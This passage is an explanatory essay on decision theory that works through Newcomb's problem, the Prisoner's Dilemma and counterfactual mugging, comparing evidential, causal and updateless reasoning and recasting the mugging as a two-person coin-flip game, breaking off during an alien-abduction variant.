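# Counterfactual mugging, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Chocolate Dilemma

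## Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two ways of choosing

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. A predictor with an excellent record tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays.

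People who argue about counterfactual mugging borrow many of their terms from two older puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both puzzles start from the ordinary way of valuing a choice, which is to calculate each option's expected value. To do this, you multiply the value of the option's outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then add up the products.

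One option *dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state. Choosing the dominant option lets you skip the probabilities, but it is a safe guide only when the states do not depend on the act. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so not studying dominates. But studying raises her chance of passing, say from 20% to 90%. With Schwarz's figures for how much she cares about passing and about fun, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. "Depend" can mean that the act helps to cause the state or that it is evidence for it. Studying is both a cause of passing and evidence for it, whereas in Newcomb's problem the act is evidence for the state but does not help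 to cause it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already studied you and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change the contents. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and you know this.

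| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave some conditions unstated. Neal (2026) states them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is as accurate about people who take one box as about people who take two. You know nothing about yourself that would make you an exception to the predictor's record. You play once, and you care only about the money, which you value in proportion to the amount.

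Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, given what you already know. To value an act, you weight its payoff in each state by the probability of that state given that you take the act. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 if you take one box and 0.01 if you take both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

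So a follower of EDT takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability R, the expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for taking both. Neal calculates that the first figure is larger once R passes 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so you evaluate both acts using the same probability, q, that the box contains the million.

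- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. Because this choice dominates, a follower of CDT takes both boxes without needing to know q.

If P stands for your probabilities and u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, EDT ranks acts by V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s) and CDT by U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s), where the states are ones your act cannot influence. At q = 0.99, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. At q = 0.01, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. EDT compares the $990,000 for one box at q = 0.99 with the $11,000 for both at q = 0.01. The two theories agree about every payoff in the table but disagree about whether q may change from one act to the other.

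People who take one box point out that nearly all of them leave with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Those who take both imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box and would advise taking both whatever she saw. They think the wealth of one-boxers proves little. Schwarz illustrates their view with airline passengers, since people in business class are richer than people in economy, but not because of where they sit. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what you will do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on which theory captures rational choice.

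The two camps disagree less about what an agent should commit to in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, say that before facing the boxes, the agent would have wanted to commit to taking one. Even if the predictor is right only 75% of the time, that commitment has an expected value of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist can accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such a theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition helps to bring about the favourable forecast, but still think the act itself irrational when the time comes to choose. However, a commitment can affect the forecast only if it comes first. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor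 worked from your DNA at birth, any later commitment would be too late, and under CDT you should again take both.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners soon afterwards for an audience of psychologists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each accomplice cares only about their own sentence. With the prison terms from Schwarz's textbook, the game looks like this.

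| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year each | You 8 years, partner 0 |
| You confess | You 0 years, partner 8 | 5 years each |

Confessing saves you one year in prison if your partner stays silent and three if your partner confesses, so it dominates staying silent. Your partner can reason the same way, so you each serve five years when you could have served one if you had both stayed silent.

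Game theorists call staying silent *cooperating* and confessing *defecting*, and they name the four payoffs. The *temptation* T goes to a player who defects alone, the *reward* R to each of two cooperators, the *punishment* P to each of two defectors, and the *sucker's payoff* S to a player who cooperates alone. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

T > R > P > S.

Here that is 0, 1, 5 and 8 years, from best to worst. Defection dominates because T > R and P > S, and mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation because R > P. Only the order matters, so the two players' payoffs can differ in size as long as each player's four payoffs follow this order. If P and S are equal, defecting is never worse than cooperating and sometimes better, so it *weakly* dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this game as a weak Prisoner's Dilemma.

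The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have to involve prison. In another story from the same entry, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's cap, and each decides separately whether to hand over their own. Suppose each values their own cap at $10 and the other's at $20. If they swap, each ends up with $20 of value, and if both keep their caps, each has $10. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other person has $30. Whoever gives away a cap therefore loses $10 of value, while the person who receives it gains $20.

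In the twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' choices are linked. Nozick considered such a version in 1969, and Yudkowsky and Soares present it with dollar payoffs. You and your exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000. If you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. You both know that you reason in the same way and will reach the same conclusion.

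A follower of CDT defects, because they can't influence the twin's choice and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates, because their own choice is conclusive evidence of the twin's, so they expect $1,000,000 if they cooperate and only $1,000 if they defect. The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's table, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same problem.

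EDT and CDT can disagree even if you and your partner are not exactly alike. Schwarz supposes that you are 80% confident your partner will do whatever you do. With the prison terms above, the expected sentence under EDT is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if you confess. Silence is better under EDT as long as your confidence is above two thirds. Under CDT, you should confess however similar the two of you are.

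Decision theorists call this family of problems *Newcomb-like*. In each, something that matters to you depends on, or is correlated with, how you decide, although your act does not cause it.

### Policies and updating

In the problems above, you make one choice and learn nothing relevant just before it. Often you do learn something first, and then it is useful to talk about a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each thing you might observe. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study policies under the statistician's name, decision rules. Suppose you hear a weather forecast each morning, either "rain" or "dry", and then decide whether to carry an umbrella. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies: always carry it, never carry it, follow the forecast, or do the reverse of what the forecast suggests. A player who moves second in a Prisoner's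 Dilemma also has four: always cooperate, always defect, copy the first player, or do the opposite. A policy also covers observations you don't make, so on a morning when you hear "rain", it still includes what you would have done on hearing "dry".

*Updating* means dropping the possibilities that an observation has ruled out before you value your options. Say it rains on half of all days and the forecast is right nine times in ten. Before you hear the forecast, there are four possibilities: rain after a forecast of rain (45%), a dry day after a forecast of rain (5%), rain after a forecast of dry (5%) and a dry day after a forecast of dry (45%). If the forecast is rain, you drop the last two and scale up the first two until they add to 100%, which raises your probability of rain from 50% to 90%. Statisticians call the earlier probabilities the *prior* and the later ones the *posterior*. The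 possibilities you dropped have no weight in your later calculations.

This gives two standpoints from which to value a choice, which many papers call *ex ante* (before the observation) and *ex post* (after it). Suppose carrying the umbrella costs you $2 in bother and a soaking costs you $10. *Ex ante*, you compare policies across all four possibilities. Going by the forecast costs $1.50 a day on average, always carrying costs $2, never carrying costs $5, and doing the reverse of the forecast costs $5.50. *Ex post*, having heard "rain", you compare acts across only the remaining possibilities. Carrying costs $2 and not carrying costs an expected $9. From both standpoints, the best choice on hearing "rain" is to carry the umbrella. They agree because the cost of a policy is a sum with one term for each forecast, and what you do on hearing "rain" affects only the "rain" term. You can therefore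 minimize each term separately, before or after you hear the forecast. In ordinary Bayesian choice, the best rule beforehand prescribes acts that are still best once the data are in, which Lim and Park describe as a well-known property. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), no other way of updating has this property under the standard axioms.

The argument requires each act to affect only one term of the sum, but with a predictor, an act can affect more than one. If someone pays you after one observation according to what you would have done after a different one, a single act affects two terms. The policy with the best total may then include an act that only loses you money when you perform it. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that was best before the observation and carries it out anyway. Wei Dai proposed this as a general rule in 2009 under the name updateless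 decision theory.

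## How counterfactual mugging works

Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision theory. Nesov calls the predictor Omega, a name the forum's readers already knew from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In that post's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has correctly predicted the choices of all 100 people observed so far.

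### The toss, the forecast and the request

The game splits into two branches when the coin lands.

```
Fair coin
 |
 |-- Tails (1/2): Omega asks you for $100
 |      |-- you pay                       -$100
 |      |-- you refuse                       $0
 |
 |-- Heads (1/2): Omega forecasts what you would do on tails
        |-- it expects you to pay      +$10,000
        |-- it expects you to refuse         $0
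```

You have a choice only if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives you the money only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you to pay regardless of what it predicts, so you learn from the request how the coin landed but nothing about yourself. Omega doesn't reveal its prediction, and you can either pay or refuse. One early commenter under Nesov's post misread Omega as announcing that they would pay, and concluded that the problem was a trick.

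Nesov begins the story after the coin toss. Omega tells you that it tossed a coin and got tails, explains what it would have done on heads, and asks you for $100. Nesov then asks you to consider the situation before the toss, when you could have followed either of two policies.

| Policy | Tails (1/2) | Heads (1/2) | Expected value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
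| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. After the coin has landed tails, only the tails payoffs count, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

The reversal is easy to see in symbols. Let a be 1 if you pay when asked and 0 if you refuse. Before the flip, your policy is worth

0.5 × (−100a) + 0.5 × (10,000a) = 4,950a,

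and a appears in both terms, whereas each act in the umbrella example appeared in only one. Updating on tails deletes the second term and raises the probability of the first to 1, which leaves −100a. The best value of a was 1 before the flip and is 0 after it.

### What the conditions rule out

Nesov attaches several conditions to the story. Without them, you could have an ordinary reason to pay or refuse, and there would be no puzzle.

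You know that Omega is completely honest, so it really did toss a fair coin and really would have paid. Without that condition, you would naturally suspect that a stranger who says you lost a coin toss and asks for $100 is a swindler. One commenter illustrated this by posting as Omega and asking every reader for $100, and another replied that they didn't believe it. Paying can still be a good policy when you have doubts, because the prize is much larger than $100. If some strangers with this story are honest and the rest are swindlers who always claim tails, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average from each honest stranger and loses $100 to each swindler. It is therefore profitable on average if more than about 2% of the strangers are honest. Making Omega honest removes the need to estimate that percentage.

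Omega can also work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. If it couldn't, its payments on heads would not depend on your policy, and being willing to pay on tails would only cost you money.

Paying has no effect on anything else in the actual world. If it earned you a favour or a good reputation, you would be buying that for $100. Nesov's postscript also rules out a less obvious benefit. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If such an event decided the toss, a copy of you would see heads and would actually receive $10,000 if you are someone who pays. Nesov therefore asks you to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches.

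You will never meet Omega again. If you met repeatedly, paying today could be an investment, since each later round is worth $4,950 on average to someone Omega expects to pay. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023), Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes once such requests from Omega are a regular part of the environment.

A commenter under Nesov's post tried to make the problem more realistic with a story about a neighbour. While you are out, a lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each. One of them will win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys a ticket for you with his own money, picks the losing one, and asks you for his $100 back. Another commenter thought you owed it to him, and many people would agree. But the story differs from counterfactual mugging in two ways. You have a long friendship with Bob and would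 like him to do you this kind of favour again, whereas you have no friendship with Omega. And nothing in the story suggests that Bob would have kept the prize if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him, whereas Omega gives you the prize only if you would have paid after losing.

Finally, you had no chance to commit yourself, because you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. If you had known about it in advance, Nesov points out, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the money and you refuse. You would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and you wouldn't need decision theory to decide to pay. The wiki entry reports general agreement that someone who can commit in advance should do so. People disagree about what to do if you haven't committed.

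A commenter objected that it isn't obvious which commitment is sensible. They imagined a second honest predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If your chance of meeting No-mega is p and your chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, a commitment to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a commitment to refuse is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is then the better commitment only if p is below about 0.33. Someone replied in the thread that you would commit to paying only in exactly the situation Nesov describes, not to paying anyone who asks. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because No-mega penalizes even that narrow commitment. A better answer is that the $4,950 figure assumes Omega exists and No-mega doesn't. Someone who expected to meet both would face a different problem and need a different calculation.

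### How accurate the predictor has to be

Nesov's arithmetic assumes that Omega never makes a mistake, but the mugging only needs a predictor slightly better than a guess. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it a common misconception that Newcomb-like problems need a perfect predictor.

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whether you are someone who pays or someone who refuses. Let B be the prize, c the cost of paying and h the chance of heads. The two policies are worth:

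- Pay if asked: h × q × B − (1 − h) × c
- Refuse if asked: h × (1 − q) × B

A person who would refuse now has some chance of the prize, because on heads the predictor may wrongly expect them to pay. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that paying is the better policy when

hB(2q − 1) > (1 − h)c.

The factor 2q − 1 is 0 for a predictor that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The left side is how much being willing to pay raises your expected prize, and the right side is how much it costs you on average. With the original figures, the condition is 5,000 × (2q − 1) > 50, so q must exceed 0.505.

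| Predictor's accuracy | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |

With a fair coin, the condition simplifies to B(2q − 1) > c, because the coin halves both the expected cost and the expected prize. The same inequality applies to Newcomb's problem under EDT, with the million as B and the $1,000 in the transparent box as c. If Omega asked for $1,000 and offered $1,000,000, its accuracy would have to exceed 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. Expected-value calculations made before the flip therefore don't distinguish the two problems.

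The coin doesn't have to be fair either. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy whenever h is greater than c/(B + c), which is about 1% for the original stakes.

The predictor's record would be harder to check in counterfactual mugging than in Newcomb's problem, where anyone can compare the forecast with the choice after someone has chosen their boxes. When the coin lands heads in the mugging, Omega decides whether to pay based on a forecast that nobody can test, because it never asks for the money. Evidence of its accuracy could come only from tosses that landed tails, and only if Omega had recorded a forecast for those too.

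### Where the problem came from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, credits counterfactual mugging to Nesov, but others had thought of something similar earlier. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who had talked to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny or walk on. The god gives the traveller a gold coin, but only if the traveller would have given the penny had there been a beggar there instead.

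Korff's general rule for such cases was to plan all your future decisions now, choosing the plan with the highest expected utility as you now see it, and then stick to it. Under this rule, you give the penny if beggars and gods are both reasonably common. Easwaran found this very odd as self-interest, since you give up a penny in the actual world so that a counterpart of yours who meets a god can have a gold coin. Korff replied that if people could get food in no other way, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. His reply relies on the daily meetings, through which a traveller who gives pennies soon receives gold coins. Nesov's version removes them, so someone who pays Omega on tails never gets anything in return.

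The computer scientist Gary Drescher had described a related case in *Good and Real* (2006), a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes one way the predictor could decide whether to fill the large box. It runs a simulation in which you see a million dollars in that box. The predictor puts the million in if the simulated you takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if the simulated you takes both.

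Drescher would take only the large box even if he could see the million inside, although the million can't vanish and taking the other box as well would add $1,000. He reasons that you can see the million only if you are going to take just the large box, so if you were to take both, it would have been empty. He notes that people who disagree with him never get to see the million, but concedes that his view is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

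The case is closer to the mugging if the predictor follows a stricter rule and puts the million in only when it expects you to take the large box alone whether you see it full or empty. Suppose its error rate is 1% in either direction. If you would take only the large box in both cases, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you would take only the large box when it is full but both boxes when it is empty, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The first policy is far better, but one time in a hundred you will see an empty box and have to turn down $1,000, which puts you in much the same position as someone who has seen the coin land tails.

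Yudkowsky published a version of the mugging in July 2009, four months after Nesov, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about decision problems he couldn't yet solve. In his version, you are asked for $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500 before the flip. He thought you should pay but had no general theory that gave this answer. He first credited the problem to Drescher's book. He later added a correction saying that Nesov had independently invented this formulation and that the book contains the transparent-box case with the stricter rule.

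### How the mugging differs from Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person who takes one box expects to find a million dollars in it. In counterfactual mugging, you know when you pay Omega that you will get nothing, because you could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

This weakens the argument, often made by people who take one box, that they end up richer. Suppose Omega plays the mugging once with each of 2,000 people, half of whom would pay and half would refuse. About 500 of the payers lose $100 each and about 500 gain $10,000 each, so the payers gain $4,950,000 as a group. The refusers break even. But only the people who get tails have a decision to make, and among them every payer is $100 poorer than every refuser. To show that payers do better, you have to count the winnings of people who never had to choose. In Newcomb's problem, everyone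 has to choose, and those who take one box are still richer.

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short LessWrong post, names the two kinds of case. In an *all-upside* case, the updateless choice benefits you in the situation you are actually in. The post's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before choosing. In a *mixed-upside* case, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that you no longer believe exist when you choose. The wiki entry contrasts the mugging with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, which it does not count as mixed-upside.

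In Parfit's hitchhiker, as Yudkowsky tells it, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a selfish driver stops. The driver will take you to town only if you will pay $100 once there, and is extremely good at telling from people's faces whether they are lying. In town, paying gains you nothing more, because the driver has already saved you. But you are alive because you were willing to pay.

A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* disputed the idea that the gain goes to you in one kind of case and to someone else in the other, arguing that it goes to a different possible self in both. The commenter said the cases differ in whether another choice would have kept you out of your present situation. A hitchhiker who was going to refuse to pay would never have reached town, but payers and refusers alike have a one-half chance of facing Omega's request, so no policy could have prevented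 it. The post's author replied that an all-upside commitment rules out some possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. The post adds that a decision theory can handle all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones. For example, EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay Omega.

The post stresses that the advantage of paying depends entirely on your prior, here the chance you gave to heads before the toss. With a fair coin, the policy of paying is worth $4,950. If the coin were loaded to land heads once in 200 tosses, the same policy would be worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so refusing would be better. A hitchhiker who faces a perfect reader of faces doesn't need this calculation, because everyone who would pay gets to town and everyone else is left in the desert. The discussion under the post includes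 a version in which Omega wants $10 in the actual world for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world that was incredibly unlikely from the start. With a perfect predictor, paying is a good policy even then, but only if the chance of the second world was above about 1 in 100,000.

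## The mugging as a coin-flip game between two people

In counterfactual mugging, you are both the person who loses $100 on tails and the person who could gain $10,000 on heads. Suppose two people take these parts instead. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide which of them is the loser and which is the winner, then asks the loser for $100. If the loser pays, the referee gives the winner $10,000. If the loser refuses, the winner gets nothing. The players can't talk to each other, will never meet again, and care only about their own money.

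This game doesn't need a predictor, because the winner's prize depends on what the loser actually does, which the referee can see. Two strangers could play it for real if someone put up the $10,000.

### The value of each policy before the flip

Each player has two policies, to pay after losing or to refuse after losing. You lose half the time, and then your own policy decides whether you hand over $100. You win the other half, and then the other player's policy decides whether you get $10,000. The expected values are:

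- Both would pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 each
- Both would refuse: $0 each
- One would refuse and the other would pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 for the refuser, and 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50 for the payer

| | Other player would pay | Other player would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $4,950 each | You −$50, other $5,000 |
| You would refuse | You $5,000, other −$50 | $0 each |

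Your expected payoff is $5,000 if you alone refuse (the temptation, T), $4,950 if you both pay (the reward, R), $0 if you both refuse (the punishment, P), and −$50 if you alone pay (the sucker's payoff, S). Since T > R > P > S, the game before the flip is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Refusing is worth $50 more to you whatever the other player's policy is, because it saves you $100 half the time. If you both refuse for this reason, each of you has an expected payoff of $0 instead of $4,950.

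Let a be 1 if you would pay and 0 if you would refuse, and let b be the same for the other player. Your expected value is

5,000b − 50a.

In the original mugging, the expected payoff was 5,000a − 50a, or 4,950a. The only change here is that b replaces a in the prize term, so setting b equal to a gives the original mugging. The mugging therefore uses only two cells of the table, the one where both would pay and the one where both would refuse. The other two are impossible because Omega is a perfect predictor, so its prediction always matches what you would do.

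Researchers who study the evolution of cooperation call this kind of Prisoner's Dilemma the donation game. Cooperating in it means paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022, *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*). Here the expected cost is $50 and the expected benefit is $5,000. The payoffs of a donation game satisfy R + P = T + S, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls "equal gains from switching". Defecting therefore gains you $50 whether the other player cooperates or defects, while in some other Prisoner's Dilemmas it gains you more against a cooperator.

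These researchers also study a version in which players move one at a time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which one player per round can accept a loss to benefit the other, and mentions a variant in which chance picks who moves. The coin-flip game is a single round of that variant. Suppose instead that each player moved once at these stakes. If both paid, each would gain $9,900. If only one paid, that player would lose $100 and the other would gain $10,000. Halving those figures gives the table above.

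Over many rounds, a loser has an ordinary reason to pay, because the other player can respond later. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations that played 26 simple strategies, with players strictly taking turns and sometimes making mistakes. When the benefit was three times the cost, 77% of the starting populations settled into a cooperative mixture. Its main strategy, Forgiver, answers a refusal with one refusal and then tries to cooperate again. Park and colleagues found that cooperation could also evolve when the order of moves was irregular. But these results depend on future rounds, so they don't apply to a loser who plays only once.

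### After the flip, only the loser chooses

Once the coin has landed, only the loser has a decision to make. If the loser pays, the loser is down $100 and the winner is up $10,000. If the loser refuses, nobody's money changes. The loser corresponds to the player that *Strategic enforcement of linear payoff relations* calls the "leader" in a round of the alternating game, whose move determines both payoffs.

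A loser who cares only about money is $100 better off refusing. Before the flip, refusing is better by $50 on average, since the chance of losing is one-half. Between strangers, then, a selfish player's best choice is the same before and after the flip, unlike in counterfactual mugging.

The coin does change what the two players could agree to. Before the flip, both would sign a contract requiring the loser to pay, because it is worth $4,950 on average to each. After the flip, only the winner would sign. The contract has to bind both players, since a promise by you alone would cost you $50 on average and gain you nothing. In the original mugging you need no partner, because your own promise to pay earns you the prize.

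### Rewarding winners for their own willingness to pay

The referee could instead give the winner $10,000 only if *the winner* would have paid after losing. The loser's choice then has no effect on the winner. The referee needs a predictor again, because the winner never gets the chance to pay or refuse.

Under these rules your payoffs don't depend on what the other player would do, and your expected value is 4,950a. Paying is the better policy for each player before the flip, but the loser saves $100 by refusing after it. Each player therefore faces a separate counterfactual mugging, though the two share a coin, so one player loses exactly when the other wins. This version can be called the paired mugging.

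| | Original mugging | Coin-flip game | Paired mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your prize depends on the willingness to pay of | You | The other player | You |
| A predictor is necessary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Best policy for a selfish stranger before the flip | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Best act for a selfish loser after the flip | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone gains because the loser pays | No | Yes, the winner | No |

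The paired mugging keeps the structure of the original but loses the interaction between the players, which was the reason to bring in a second person. It contains no Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither player can benefit at the other's expense.

The coin-flip game keeps the interaction but loses more of the original problem. The most important change is that when you pay as the loser, someone in the next room gets $10,000, whereas nobody gets it when you pay Omega on tails. If you value a dollar in that person's pocket at more than a cent in your own, you already have a reason to pay in the game, but that reason doesn't apply to paying Omega.

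The substitution also adds a reason to refuse. A player who refuses in the coin-flip game may hope to benefit from the other player's generosity without paying, which is the usual motive for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This isn't possible in the mugging, because only your own willingness to pay could earn you the prize. So a person could consistently pay a real winner but refuse Omega, or pay Omega but refuse to pay for a stranger's prize.

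### Exact twins

The coin-flip game comes closer to the mugging if the players think alike. Suppose you play it with your exact twin from the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, so that if one of you would pay after losing, the other would too. This rules out the two cells in which only one player would pay, leaving $4,950 each or $0 each.

Before the flip, a follower of EDT pays and a follower of CDT refuses, for the same reasons that the first cooperates and the second defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. According to Soares and Fallenstein, many decision theorists hold that you should defect even against a perfect copy of yourself. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because the choices are logically connected and one copy can't cooperate while the other defects.

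Soares and Fallenstein add that the copy doesn't need to be perfect. Cooperating with someone who will take the same action as you 90% of the time seems prudent to them. With that likeness, before the coin is flipped, EDT values paying at 0.9 × $5,000 − $50 = $4,450 and refusing at 0.1 × $5,000 = $500. These figures are the same as for a mugging by a predictor who is right 90% of the time, because the players' likeness has the same role in the calculation as the predictor's accuracy. The break-even point is also the same, at 50.5%.

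After the flip, a selfish loser gains nothing from being similar to their twin. If you lose and pay, you learn that your twin would also have paid after losing. But your twin won, so paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing. An EDT follower who was willing to pay before the flip now refuses.

To see what caused the change, suppose the referee tosses the coin and covers it before anyone looks, so the result is fixed but unknown. Each twin writes "pay" or "refuse" on a card, which the referee will apply to whichever of them has lost. Then the referee uncovers the coin and lets the loser choose again.

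| | Coin covered | Coin shows that you lost |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay: $4,950 against $0 | Refuse: $0 against −$100 |
| CDT | Refuse: better by $50 | Refuse: better by $100 |

When the coin is uncovered, the players learn who lost, but no cause or payoff changes. The follower of EDT switches from paying to refusing, despite still giving full weight to the link between the twins, so updating is enough to produce refusal. Ignoring that link is also enough, since the follower of CDT refuses even while the coin is covered. To pay as the loser for selfish reasons, you have to both count your twin's matching policy as a reason to pay and keep giving weight to the possibility that you won.

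Even when only one of the twins has a move, the loser's choice is still perfect evidence of what the other twin would have done. The refusal therefore comes from updating, not from losing the link between the twins. While the coin was covered, the loser had a one-half chance of profiting from the twin's willingness, and updating reduced that chance to zero.

If the cards are binding, twins who follow EDT each have an expected gain of $4,950. If the loser can choose again after seeing the coin, both twins can foresee that the loser will refuse to pay, so the game is worth nothing to either of them.

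In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) describes a similar game with 1,000 identical agents. Each can do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. If the agents also have identical information and no way to randomize, they must all do the same thing. If they all volunteered, each would lose $1 and gain nothing, so they all do nothing.

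In a second version, each agent learns its own serial number, from 1 to 1,000, so one can volunteer while the rest don't. Followers of CDT and EDT still refuse, because a volunteer loses $1 for certain and can't do worse by refusing. The result is different under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In the form of FDT that loops considers, an agent finds the best policy before taking its own number into account. One such policy is for only number 1 to volunteer. Before the numbers are known, each agent's expected gain from this policy is 0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1, or almost $999,000.

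The agent that has to volunteer is in much the same position as the twin who loses. It volunteers because it would have benefited if it had been one of the others. As loops points out, an agent that already knows its number might not want to adopt FDT, just as a follower of CDT wouldn't want to adopt it after losing Omega's toss.

The agents in the numbered game also have to break a tie in the same way, because the policy that picks number 1 is no better than the policy that picks number 2. A commenter asked whether a good decision theory should be able to pick one instead of tossing a coin. In the coin-flip game, the referee's coin breaks the tie, and both twins can follow the same simple policy of paying if they lose.

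### The alien abduction

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Emile accidentally came up with a two-person version of the mugging in the post *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition*. Omega kidnaps you and an alien from a distant planet, then tosses a coin to decide which of you gets to choose what happens, and you get the choice. You can go home unharmed and let the alien die, or lose an arm so that both of you go home. Omega will wipe everyone's memory afterwards. You know nothing about the alien's values or what it would have chosen in your place.

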